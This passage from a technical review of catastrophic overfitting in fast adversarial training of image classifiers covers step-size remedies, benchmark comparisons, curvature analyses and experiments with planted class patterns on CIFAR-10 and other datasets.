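If the loss were linear, moving a fraction $k$ of the way would raise it by $k\,\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, which is always largest at $k = 1$, so there would be no reason to test shorter steps. Once a pocket has formed, the full step is no longer the most harmful point on the line, but FGSM training still uses it. Kim and colleagues concluded that the problem is caused by the perturbation's fixed length rather than its direction.

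Their remedy keeps the perturbation's direction but chooses its length for each image. It computes the random-start FGSM perturbation $\delta$ once, then runs the network on the clean image $x$ and on $c$ evenly spaced points, $x + \delta/c,\ x + 2\delta/c,\ \dots,\ x + \delta$. It trains on the first of these that the network misclassifies, or on the full perturbation if it misclassifies none. In the one-dimensional example with $c = 3$, the first test point after the image is $t \approx 2.7$, where the score is about −0.6. Training would use that point and start to fill in the pocket.

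Early in training, the network gets most clean images wrong, so the method trains mainly on clean images. The average perturbation grows as the network improves.

The table compares the method with others after 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. PGD accuracy is for 50 steps with ten random restarts.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
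| FGSM, random start | 84.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| Remedy, $c = 3$ | 87.7% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 3.9 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 83.9% | 31.7% | 30.9% | 13.6 |
| Two-step PGD | 86.6% | 36.0% | 34.8% | 4.5 |
| Seven-step PGD | 84.4% | 40.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 |

The remedy prevented the collapse and increased training time by only about a fifth, because the extra points need just a forward pass through the network, with no gradients. It also worked on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where ordinary random-start training collapsed after epoch 49. It reached 7.8% robust accuracy there, compared with 10.3% for two-step PGD.

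The method evidently works because it chooses the perturbation size for each image, not because its perturbations are smaller on average. It does use smaller perturbations than FGSM for much of the training, so Kim and colleagues tested whether size alone explained its success. They recorded the method's average perturbation size in each epoch and used it as the budget for ordinary random-start training, but that network still underwent catastrophic overfitting.

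*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) adds some evidence that images differ in the step size they tolerate. Its experiments trained separate networks on groups of CIFAR-10 training images, divided by gradient size. As the step size increased, the networks trained on the images with the largest gradients collapsed first. The paper also suggests that large steps may lower the loss only near the edge of the perturbation budget and raise it inside.

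### How the remedy fared in later tests

Later comparisons were less favourable. De Jorge and colleagues trained for 30 epochs, chose the best settings for the remedy at each budget, and measured accuracy under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10:

| Budget | Plain FGSM | Remedy | N-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.4% | 74.7% | 79.4% |
| 4/255 | 67.1% | 60.5% | 67.1% |
| 6/255 | 56.3% | 49.0% | 56.6% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
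| 12/255 | 0.0% | 13.1% | 36.4% |
| 16/255 | 0.0% | 1.9% | 27.7% |

At budgets where plain FGSM doesn't collapse, the remedy lowers robust accuracy by five to seven points, probably because it trains on the shortest perturbation that fools the network, when longer ones would often do more harm. Clean accuracy was correspondingly high, between 88% and 93%. At large budgets the remedy hardly protects the network, and de Jorge and colleagues could not prevent the collapse there even with twice as many test points.

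The remedy's small lead over GradAlign in the original paper also seems to depend on the long training schedule. In the 30-epoch runs, GradAlign was fifteen points ahead at 8/255. Over 200 epochs, robust overfitting probably lowered the accuracy of every method that did not collapse.

A third group, Pan and Yao (2026), trained more than twenty fast methods under identical conditions in *FastAT Benchmark*, using weight averaging, label smoothing and the best checkpoint from each run. On CIFAR-10, the remedy had 51.5% accuracy under 50-step PGD but only 38.3% under AutoAttack. This 13-point gap is far larger than N-FGSM's five points, which suggests that PGD overestimates the remedy's robustness in this setting. Plain FGSM reached 37.3% under AutoAttack, so the remedy gained only one point over stopping FGSM training at its best checkpoint. Training with the remedy took 2,121 seconds, compared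 with 6,954 for multi-step PGD.

### A collapse without a pocket

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, independently studied the same question and compared two attacks. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 with plain FGSM at 8/255, and it collapsed around epoch 13. Before the collapse, longer FGSM steps caused more errors than shorter ones. Afterwards, a step of about 20% of the full length caused the most errors, and accuracy rose again with longer steps. Cross-sections through the input space showed a new decision boundary along the FGSM direction, much as Kim and colleagues had described.

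The other attack was a one-step version of DeepFool. DeepFool treats the network as linear, calculates the smallest perturbation that would reach the decision boundary, and normally repeats this until the class changes. The one-step version calculates the perturbation once and lengthens it by 2%. Unlike FGSM, it therefore moves each image by a different distance.

Training with one-step DeepFool also collapsed, but more slowly. Accuracy under PGD-10 began to fall around epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65. This time, the attack's perturbations shrank until they no longer reached the boundary. No new boundary appeared along the attack direction, and longer steps remained more harmful than shorter ones.

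A steeper gradient can produce this effect because DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary as the score divided by the slope. With a score of 3 and a slope of ½, the estimate is 6. If the slope at the image rises to 2, the estimate drops to 1.5, even if the true boundary is farther away.

The DeepFool result is a serious problem for distortion as a general theory of catastrophic overfitting, because a network can collapse without misclassified pockets on the attack line, and varying the length of the perturbation does not prevent it. The result is still consistent with the broader idea that a network can fit the one point it trains on and fail elsewhere. Kim and colleagues' remedy runs the network to check whether a perturbation reaches the boundary, which one-step DeepFool never does.

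### Which comes first

If pockets cause the collapse, they should appear before robustness is lost or at the same time. Kim and colleagues saw both happen at the same time, but some of that overlap follows automatically from the limit on robust accuracy. A finer timeline by Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli suggests that most pockets appear after robustness is lost.

They resumed the plain FGSM run at epoch 12 and evaluated it over the next four epochs of 196 batches each. The network stayed robust until about batch 140. Between batches 140 and 392, PGD-10 accuracy fell to zero, but accuracy under FGSM steps of 20%, 60% and 100% rose, and the three values were nearly equal. The whole FGSM direction had become harmless, so the harmful perturbations must have been mostly in other directions. The 20% step became more harmful than the full one only after batch 392, and the gradient norm then increased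 quickly.

Pan's 2026 measurements match this order. The cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and PGD-10 accuracy collapsed only afterwards.

This evidence is limited because Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tracked only three step lengths by batch, so they could have missed narrow pockets elsewhere on the line. They also used plain FGSM, whereas Kim and colleagues used a random start. Still, it is hard to see how pockets on the FGSM line could have started a collapse in which that whole line had become safe for most images.

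### Is the unchecked interval the cause?

Several experiments show that training at a fixed distance is not enough to produce a collapse, though it might still be what allows one, even if pockets form late.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's test of the corner conjecture is the clearest evidence against the claim that catastrophic overfitting comes from the perturbations' fixed length and not their direction. The network trained only on full-length perturbations, but it stayed robust because ten-step PGD had chosen their directions.

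Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli report two more cases. In the first, they trained with plain FGSM at a budget of 8/255 but used a shorter fixed step. A step of 5/255 kept 36.4% robust accuracy after 200 epochs, while a step of 6/255 ended at 0.1%, though both step sizes leave the interval between the image and the training point unchecked. In the second, they took random-start perturbations with a step size of 0.75 times the budget and stretched them to the same length as plain FGSM's. That network also kept 36.4%, while plain FGSM with perturbations of this length ended at zero. The two kinds of perturbation differed only in direction, and the random-start ones were closer to random noise.

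The interval also cannot explain the timing of catastrophic overfitting. In Kim and colleagues' run, it was just as unchecked during epochs 45 to 72, when the network was robust, as it was before and after.

Training inside the interval does help. Kim and colleagues' remedy, which does this, prevents the collapse at 8/255, and their control with matched average budgets is good evidence that smaller perturbations are not the whole reason. De Jorge and colleagues used an even simpler method. They multiplied each random-start FGSM perturbation by a random number between 0 and 1, without testing whether the result fooled the network. This prevented the collapse at every budget they tried and gave higher robust accuracy than Kim and colleagues' remedy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and SVHN.

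Random lengths expose the network to the whole interval over many epochs, so a pocket would eventually raise the training loss. That fits the idea of an unchecked interval, but it also means there is no need to look for the first harmful point. However, random scaling also halves the average perturbation, and shorter steps alone can prevent a collapse. A control with a fixed length equal to that average would separate the two explanations.

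Most plausibly, the unchecked interval lets the network satisfy the training objective without becoming robust. Whether the network does so depends on other factors, including how good the attack's direction is.

### Distortion and curvature

Kim and colleagues saw their account as compatible with the curvature view. They wrote that a distorted boundary inevitably makes the loss surface highly curved, and suggested that GradAlign works because a more linear loss makes distortion less likely.

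The one-dimensional example shows why the two go together. A straight line that is positive at both ends is positive everywhere between them, so a pocket requires a bend. How sharp a bend depends on the scores at the ends. If both are at least $a$, the step has length $\varepsilon$, and the second derivative of a smooth score never exceeds $M$, then

$$s(t) \ge a - \tfrac{1}{8}M\varepsilon^2$$

for every point in between. A pocket can form only if $M \ge 8a/\varepsilon^2$. With $a = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 8$, this minimum is 0.375, and the bent curve in the example has a second derivative of 0.5. Doubling the budget would reduce the minimum to a quarter, which may be part of the reason why larger budgets are harder to train with.

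High curvature does not always produce distortion. A score can bend sharply without falling below zero, and the loss can be highly curved in directions that FGSM does not take. Curvature can also make FGSM fail without distortion.

Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, tried to remove distortion by controlling curvature. They too blamed FGSM's fixed step, but their method penalises the error of the straight-line approximation,

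$$\left|L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^\top\nabla_x L(x)\right|,$$

alongside changes to the attack and the training loss. Their plots show a misclassified interval in a network trained with plain FGSM and none in theirs, which reached 49.6% accuracy under 50-step PGD at 8/255. The plots fit the idea that linearity prevents pockets, but they do not isolate the penalty's effect. When Li and Yu removed the penalty and kept their other changes, PGD accuracy fell from 54.1% to 46.1% in their ablation tests, so the other changes had already been enough to avoid a collapse.

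Curvature also applies to the DeepFool case, which distortion does not. In both collapses that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli reported, the full DeepFool attack needed more iterations to find the nearest boundary, a sign that the network had become less linear around the images. The gradient norm also rose in both, but it ended almost ten times higher after FGSM training than after DeepFool training.

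## Inducing the collapse with planted features, 2022 to 2023

With the same network and attack, FGSM training fails at smaller budgets on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. Distorted boundaries and high curvature describe a network around the time of a collapse, but they don't explain this difference. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for the cause in the images. They added a faint pattern to every image, with a different pattern for each class, and FGSM training then collapsed at budgets where it is stable on the original images. They first described the experiments in a workshop paper, *Catastrophic overfitting is a bug but also a feature* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues, 2022), and extended them to more datasets and networks in a 2023 journal version.

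### Why they changed the data

In an ordinary run, the gradients, the curvature and the decision boundary all change within a few hundred batches. The order of these changes gives some evidence of what causes what, but it can't show what would have happened without one of them.

Comparing datasets has a similar weakness. SVHN and CIFAR-10 differ in what their images show, how many training images they contain and how hard they are to classify. Any of these differences could be why one collapses sooner.

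Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues intervened by changing only the images, keeping the network, the attack, the budget and the training schedule fixed. If training collapses on the changed images and not on the originals, the change must be responsible. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had also intervened, by setting a filter to zero, but in a network that had already collapsed. They showed what kept the loss non-linear, but not why training had produced such a filter.

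Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also had a practical reason to plant a feature. They suspected that the collapse involves features that are easy to learn and predict the class well, but are not robust. They thought such features would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to identify in real photographs. When experimenters plant a feature, they know its shape, strength and relation to the label.

### Building the planted datasets

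Each image $x$ with label $y$ becomes

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y),$$

where $v(y)$ is the pattern for class $y$ and $\beta$ is its strength. The labels stay the same. The test images receive patterns as well, according to their true classes, so a network that has learned the patterns can use them at test time. At $\beta = 0$ the dataset is the original one, which serves as the control.

Every image of a class contains the same pattern, and no image of another class does, so the patterns predict the label perfectly. They are also linearly separable, meaning a classifier can tell them apart from weighted sums of the pixel values. Networks learn such features quickly.

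Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues took the patterns from the two-dimensional discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. For an image of 32 × 32 pixels, the pattern with frequencies $k$ and $l$ has the value

$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi k\,(i+\tfrac12)}{32}\right)\cos\left(\frac{\pi l\,(j+\tfrac12)}{32}\right)$$

in column $i$ and row $j$, counting from zero. They chose low frequencies, for which the values change slowly across the image, and then binarised each pattern by replacing positive values with +1 and negative values with −1. With $k = 1$ and $l = 0$, this gives +1 in the left half of the image and −1 in the right half. With $k = l = 1$, it gives four quadrants with alternating signs. Planting the left–right pattern at $\beta = 8/255$ makes the left half of a photograph slightly brighter and the right half slightly darker.

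The planted patterns are low-frequency because photographs also contain many gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground. The patterns therefore overlap with what is already in the image, and the next subsection shows why this matters. Binarising the patterns makes their strength $\beta$ directly comparable to the attack budget $\varepsilon$. Each pattern moves every pixel value by exactly $\beta$, just as FGSM moves it by exactly $\varepsilon$, so an attacker whose budget equals $\beta$ can erase the pattern completely. The regular shapes are also easy to recognise in a picture of an adversarial perturbation, so one can see whether an attack targets them.

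### A classifier that uses only the planted feature

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used two short propositions to show, for a simple case, how strong a planted pattern has to be before a classifier can rely on it alone.

There are two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and every image has length 1. The planted pattern is a direction $u$, also of length 1, which is added to images of one class and subtracted from images of the other, so that $\tilde{x} = x + \beta y u$. The original images overlap with the pattern by at most $\gamma$:

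$$-\gamma \le u^\top x \le \gamma .$$

The classifier uses only the planted direction and returns the sign of $u^\top\tilde{x}$. The budget here limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$, instead of the change to each pixel.

The classifier is accurate on every clean image if $\beta > \gamma$. To prove this, multiply its score by the label. Since $y^2 = 1$ and $u^\top u = 1$,

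$$y\,u^\top\tilde{x} = y\,u^\top x + \beta \ge \beta - \gamma > 0,$$

so the score always has the same sign as the label.

The classifier is also robust up to radius $\beta - \gamma$. A perturbation changes the score by $u^\top\delta$, which cannot exceed $\|\delta\|_2$ in size because $u$ has length 1. Therefore

$$y\,u^\top(\tilde{x}+\delta) \ge \beta - \gamma - \|\delta\|_2,$$

which stays positive for every perturbation shorter than $\beta - \gamma$. The radius can't be any larger if some image has the worst possible overlap, $y\,u^\top x = -\gamma$. Moving that image by $\beta - \gamma$ against the pattern puts it exactly on the decision boundary.

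The classifier therefore needs a pattern with a strength of about $\varepsilon + \gamma$ to withstand an attack with budget $\varepsilon$. When $\beta$ lies between $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon + \gamma$, the pattern identifies the class of every clean image but is too weak to do so under attack.

With an overlap of $\gamma = 0.3$, a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.6$ and a strength of $\beta = 0.8$, the classifier is accurate because 0.8 is greater than 0.3, but its radius is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, less than the budget. The table compares this case with a weaker and a stronger pattern. Each score is the worst image's score multiplied by its label, so a negative score is an error.

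| Strength β | Worst score, clean | Worst score, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

At $\beta = 0.8$, the attack succeeds only on some images. An image of class +1 with $u^\top x = 0.3$ has a clean score of 1.1, which the attack reduces to 0.5. An image of the same class with $u^\top x = -0.3$ drops from 0.5 to −0.1, so it is misclassified. The attack succeeds on images whose own content opposes the planted pattern by more than 0.2. To classify those images robustly, the classifier would have to use other information in the photograph.

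The same argument works for pixel budgets. Let $v$ be a pattern of +1s and −1s over $d$ pixel values, and let the classifier use the average $\tfrac{1}{d}v^\top\tilde{x}$. Planting the pattern shifts this average by $\beta$, and an attacker who can change each value by up to $\varepsilon$ can shift it back by at most $\varepsilon$. The required strength is again the budget plus the overlap, provided the overlap is also measured as an average. With more than two classes, the classifier compares the averages for different patterns. If two patterns disagree on half of the pixels, the attacker can still change the comparison by at most $\varepsilon$, so the required strength is the same.

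Suppose the planted pattern is the left–right one, with a strength of 8/255, and the attack budget is 6/255. The attack leaves 2/255 of the pattern. If the left half of the original photograph is on average 4/255 darker than the right half, the photograph's overlap with the pattern is −2/255, which cancels what remains. A larger difference in the same direction causes an error. Many photographs have larger differences between their halves, so a pattern slightly stronger than the budget is unlikely to be robust by itself.

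The propositions describe one simple classifier, and a deep network can do better. For example, it could detect the sudden jump in brightness where a binarised pattern changes sign, which a smooth sky or wall would not contain. The calculation therefore predicts a range of strengths at which the pattern is useful but insufficient, without giving the exact limits of that range for a network. It also involves no training and applies equally to PGD and FGSM training, so it does not explain why one of them collapses.

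### Three outcomes on CIFAR-10

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 with plain FGSM, using the full budget as the step size. They trained for 30 epochs and repeated each setting with three random seeds. They tried budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255, with pattern strengths from zero to about 25/255. They measured robust accuracy at the training budget with 50-step PGD and ten random restarts.

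At budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, the outcome depended on how the strength compared with the budget:

| Strength β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Well below the budget | as on the original images | as on the original images |
| Slightly above the budget | nearly 100% | 0% |
| Far above the budget | nearly 100% | high |

The control runs on the original images did not collapse at either budget, so a barely noticeable pattern was enough to remove the network's robustness.

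The planted patterns that cause the collapse are those that predict the class but are too weak to withstand the attack. The size of the change to the images can't be the cause, because a pattern far above the budget alters the images more than one close to the budget, yet FGSM training on the stronger pattern works very well.

At 2/255, no strength produced a collapse. Like clean accuracy, robust accuracy stayed near its original value for weak patterns and rose for strong ones, though it was lower throughout. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues do not explain why no collapse occurred at this budget. One possibility is that the range of harmful strengths is narrower, since its width equals the budget in the simple classifier. Another is that a misclassified pocket requires a sharper bend when the budget is small.

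At 8/255, training collapsed for most strengths of the planted patterns. Plain FGSM training also collapses at this budget on the original images, so these runs can't show whether the patterns contributed.

### Which features the trained networks use

The accuracies alone don't prove that a network ignores weak patterns and relies on strong ones, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the networks trained at 6/255 on three versions of the CIFAR-10 test images. The first version had the same planted patterns as the training images, and the second had none. The third had the patterns shuffled between classes, so that a photograph of a dog might carry the pattern for ships. A network that uses only the photographs should do equally well on all three, while one that uses only the patterns should do well on the first version and misclassify nearly everything in the third.

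With a strength of 2/255, the three accuracies were the same, so the network did not noticeably use the patterns. With a strength of 20/255, clean and robust accuracy were almost perfect on the matching version and close to 0% on the shuffled one. Random guessing would give 10%, so the network was relying on the wrong patterns and not on the photographs. Its accuracy on images without patterns was also very low.

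The strong-pattern network therefore withstands every attack within the budget on images that contain the patterns, but it has learned little about dogs or ships. Its high robust accuracy shows that the pattern alone can be enough to classify these images robustly, but does not show how well the network would handle ordinary photographs.

At 8/255, where training collapses, the network at first used both the photographs and the patterns. The next section describes how it later stopped using one of them.

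A neighbouring line of research provides a useful comparison. Some researchers add noise to a dataset, with one noise pattern per class, in order to make it useless to anyone who trains on it without permission. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with such noise and tested it on clean ones:

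| Strength of the noise | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 17.50% | 86.95% |
| 6/255 | 10.05% | 86.89% |
| 8/255 | 9.85% | 86.32% |

Under standard training, the network learns the noise and almost nothing else, and its accuracy is no better than chance at the two higher strengths. It largely fails to learn the noise when trained adversarially. This agrees with the weak-pattern result of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, and it shows that the attacks keep the network from learning weak patterns, since without them it readily learns a pattern of only 4/255.

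### Other datasets, networks and attacks

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the experiment in several other settings. In each, they looked for a budget at which plain FGSM training is stable on the original images, then varied the strength of the planted patterns. The table lists the replications from the workshop paper and the original CIFAR-10 experiment.

| Images | Planted patterns | Budget | Original images collapse at | Planted images collapse when β is |
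|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 low-frequency | 4/255 and 6/255 | 8/255 | close to or slightly above the budget |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 random | 6/255 | 8/255 | close to the budget |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 low-frequency | 5/255 | 6/255 | slightly below the budget |
| SVHN | 10 low-frequency | 4/255 | 6/255 | close to the budget |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean budget | one per class | 1.5 | about 2 | close to the budget |

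The CIFAR-100 runs used the 100 lowest-frequency patterns, one for each class. Some of these vary faster across the image than the ten used for CIFAR-10 and probably overlap less with the photographs. By the argument above, that would lower the range of strengths at which a pattern is useful but not sufficient. This may explain why the collapse appeared slightly below the budget rather than above it, though Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did not test this.

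For each of three seeds, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also generated ten new random patterns of +1s and −1s, which look like static. Training at 6/255 still collapsed when the patterns' strength was close to the budget, so the effect does not depend on low frequencies or on a particular set of patterns.

Random patterns still overlap slightly with the photographs. If the pixel values of an image vary by about 0.25 around their mean, their average overlap with a random pattern is typically $0.25/\sqrt{3072}$, or roughly 1/255, which is small compared with a budget of 6/255. Either a small overlap is enough to produce the collapse, or overlap matters less than the choice of low-frequency patterns implied. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues ran a stricter test, with the overlap removed altogether, as part of their work on the mechanism.

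The SVHN evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues report that their control runs at 4/255 did not collapse. But in de Jorge and colleagues' experiments, models trained with plain FGSM were already much less robust at this budget than models trained with PGD. FGSM training on SVHN therefore seems close to failure at 4/255 even without a planted pattern. The drop with planted patterns also appears incomplete, since the plotted robust accuracy does not reach zero.

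For the Euclidean budget, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues replaced FGSM with the fast gradient method, which moves the image along the gradient itself instead of its sign. A budget of 1.5 is larger than most researchers use, but it is similar to the pixel budgets in the other experiments, since moving all 3,072 pixel values by 7/255 gives a Euclidean length of $\tfrac{7}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.5$. Training on planted images collapsed at this budget, but not at a budget of 1 at any of the strengths they tried.

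In the Euclidean experiment, the networks' accuracy under attack was never much above 20%, so they had little robustness to lose. The patterns alone did not produce high robustness either, even at the largest strength of 3, which amounts to a change of about 14/255 per pixel value. This replication shows that a collapse can happen under another kind of budget, but it does not reproduce all three outcomes.

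In the journal version, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also induced the collapse in a WideResNet, and on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Both datasets have larger images than CIFAR-10. The effect is therefore not limited to very small images or to one network.

### How far the planted features lower the limit

The experiments show that changing the data alone can bring on the collapse. The workshop paper describes this as a causal link between the structure of the data and the onset of catastrophic overfitting. The title of the journal version makes the weaker claim that discriminative non-robust features can induce it. The stronger wording is justified for the planted datasets, because the control runs differ only in the images. The experiments do not settle whether features of this kind cause the collapse on ordinary photographs.

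The replications differ in how much effect the planted patterns had. On CIFAR-100, training collapsed at 5/255 with the planted images and at 6/255 with the original ones, one step apart. The Euclidean result, with collapses at 1.5 and about 2, is also close to the ordinary limit. Near that limit, many kinds of small change might make a run collapse, perhaps even a different random seed.

The CIFAR-10 result at 4/255 is much harder to dismiss. Plain FGSM training on the original images works up to 6/255, but the planted patterns reduced robust accuracy to zero at 4/255. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues stress that earlier work had not seen the collapse at such small budgets. Training at 2/255 remained stable at every pattern strength, so the patterns appear to lower the limit on stable training rather than remove it. They moved it from between 6/255 and 8/255 to between 2/255 and 4/255.

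This also makes the difference between SVHN and CIFAR-10 less puzzling. If a pattern of a few steps in brightness can halve the budget that a dataset tolerates, two collections of photographs could easily have different limits because of the features they contain. The planted experiments show that this explanation is possible, but they do not identify which SVHN features would be responsible.

In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) produced a similar failure without planting anything in the images. They used TE, an adversarial training method with ten-step PGD that normally avoids robust overfitting. Expecting that regularity across a batch would give the network an easy shortcut, they applied the same random change, such as a rotation, to every image in the batch instead of the usual different change to each. Accuracy on the test images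 then changed over training much as it does with FGSM. In FGSM training itself, adding separate noise to each image prevented catastrophic overfitting.

That experiment is weaker evidence about features in the data, because the shared rotation carries no information about an individual image's class and changes how training presents the images more than what they contain. Li and colleagues also judged the similarity to FGSM training from accuracy curves and a measure of how the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. They did not show that the same mechanism caused both failures. With a ten-step attack, the failure could be closer to robust overfitting than to a sudden collapse.

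## From planted features to high curvature

The planted patterns cause a collapse when they predict the class but are too weak to withstand the attack. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose an explanation. The network learns the pattern first because it is easy. The pattern is not enough under attack, so the network also extracts harder features from the photograph and combines the two. This makes the loss more non-linear, until a single gradient no longer describes it well and FGSM stops finding harmful perturbations. The harder features then no longer help, so the network drops them and relies on the pattern alone.

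The end state is a shortcut, an easily learned rule that satisfies the training objective without giving real robustness. Tramèr and colleagues had already described such a state as a degenerate minimum. The chain adds a reason why a partly robust network would end up there.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the chain on CIFAR-10 with a pattern strength of 8/255 and a perturbation budget of 6/255. At these settings, the patterns cause catastrophic overfitting in plain FGSM training.

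### Which features the network uses

They trained one network normally, one with FGSM and one with ten-step PGD. During training, they evaluated each network on test images with matching, shuffled or no patterns.

A network that uses both the pattern and the photograph should be more accurate than chance on the shuffled images, and more accurate with matching patterns than with none. The table shows clean accuracy.

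| Training | Matching patterns | No patterns | Shuffled patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | almost perfect | close to guessing | almost zero |
| Ten-step PGD | higher than without patterns | above guessing | above guessing |
| FGSM, before the collapse | similar to PGD | similar to PGD | similar to PGD |
| FGSM, after the collapse | high | falls | falls |

Standard training produced a network that used almost only the pattern, while PGD training produced one that used both sources of information. Since the images were the same, the attack must have caused the difference, which supports the claim that a network adds harder features only when it needs them.

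The FGSM network at first used both the pattern and the photograph. When its robust accuracy on the matching images dropped to zero, its accuracy on the other two versions also fell, and it began to resemble the normally trained network. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues report this collapse at about epoch 10 in the workshop paper and about epoch 8 in the journal version.

A network trained only on images with patterns might do badly on images without them because such images are unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity is a less likely explanation for the drop on the shuffled images, which contain the usual patterns. But the shuffled images show only which source of information prevails when the pattern and the photograph conflict. The network might still extract features from the photograph and give them too little weight to change its answer.

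### What remains in the last layers

To check this, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal outputs to find out what information those outputs contain. They trained a logistic regression on the outputs of the second-to-last layer to classify the original CIFAR-10 images. If the network still held information about the photographs but had stopped using it, the probe's accuracy should have stayed high.

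The probe's accuracy rose throughout PGD training. During FGSM training, it rose at the same rate until the collapse and then declined, so the network lost some of the information itself.

However, the network did not lose all of it. The plotted probe accuracies lie roughly between 50% and 70%, far above guessing even at the low end. An untrained network's outputs can also support a fairly accurate probe, so the level alone doesn't show how much the training contributed. The change over time is more informative, and suggests that the network discards part of what it learned about the photographs and doesn't use much of the rest.

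*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) later found a similar loss of learned features on unmodified images. It examined features that help to recognise several classes, as wheels do for cars and trucks. During fast adversarial training, the network's use of these features grew along with its robustness, but had almost disappeared after the collapse. These shared features are not necessarily the harder ones in the proposed chain. Because the study compared checkpoints from before and after the collapse, the loss could as easily be a result of the collapse as part of its cause.

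### The rise in curvature

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also tracked curvature, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. It rose steeply in the early epochs under both FGSM and PGD training. It soon levelled off under PGD, but under FGSM it kept rising, jumped sharply at the collapse, and ended about 100 times higher than under PGD.

The plotted values range from around 0.1 to more than 10. For a perturbation as long as FGSM's at 6/255, the curvature term can add at most about $0.85\,\lambda_{\max}$ to the loss, which is less than 0.1 at the bottom of the range and about 8.5 at the top. For comparison, a network that guesses among ten classes has a loss of 2.3. The term FGSM ignores therefore hardly matters at low curvature, but at high curvature it could be large enough to make a confident, correct classification wrong.

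Curvature also rose under PGD, so the rise cannot simply be a defect of FGSM. But PGD training limits how sharply the loss can bend. If the loss bends upwards inside the budget, PGD's later steps reach a point with a higher loss, and training then lowers the loss there. FGSM takes its direction only from the gradient at the original image, so the training loss may not reflect much of the bending.

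The claim that curvature rises because the network combines features is harder to establish. In the PGD run, the probe's accuracy and the curvature followed similar paths, as expected if the network became more non-linear to extract information from the photographs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also cite earlier findings that the loss of a normally trained network curves most in directions that separate the classes. But many quantities rise early in training and then level off, so the similarity between the probe's accuracy and the curvature is weak evidence that one causes the other.

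A network could combine features linearly, by taking a weighted sum of the evidence from the pattern and the photograph. It needs non-linearity when the weight of one feature should depend on another. For example, a network might rely on a clear pattern but use the photograph when the pattern is faint. The experiments do not show which kind of combination the networks learned.

The hundredfold difference in curvature also needs some care. If $J$ contains the gradients of the class scores and $p$ the predicted probabilities, the exact Hessian of a ReLU network, which misses the creases, is

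$$H = J^\top\left(\text{diag}(p)-pp^\top\right)J .$$

This expression grows with the square of the scores' steepness. At the same predicted probabilities, making the scores ten times steeper would raise the curvature a hundredfold without adding any creases. Kim and colleagues found that gradients become much steeper in a collapse, so some of the curvature in an exact Hessian would come from that steepness. Pictures of the perturbations provide separate evidence that the gradient had become a poor guide.

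### How FGSM stops working

In the pictures Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues published, the FGSM perturbations clearly showed the planted patterns before the collapse, with some disturbance from the photographs. After the collapse, the perturbations looked like noise.

Adversarial perturbations usually resemble the features a network relies on, in both normally trained and robust networks. After the collapse, this network relied almost entirely on the patterns, so an effective attack should have targeted them, but FGSM no longer did.

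A noisy perturbation barely weakens the pattern. A perturbation that opposes the pattern at every pixel value reduces its strength by 6/255, from 8/255 to 2/255. A random perturbation reinforces the pattern at about half of the 3,072 values and opposes it at the other half. The net change is typically about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 2%, of the full 6/255, which is about 0.1/255. The network can therefore use the pattern almost as well as it could without the attack, which explains its high accuracy on FGSM images.

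Reliance on the planted pattern doesn't by itself explain why robust accuracy fell to zero. Even under the strongest attack, a linear classifier that uses only the pattern would still correctly classify photographs whose own brightness happens to agree with it. The collapsed network failed on essentially every image, so it must have used the pattern in a more fragile way, presumably because of its high curvature. Reliance on a non-robust feature and high curvature both seem to contribute to the collapse.

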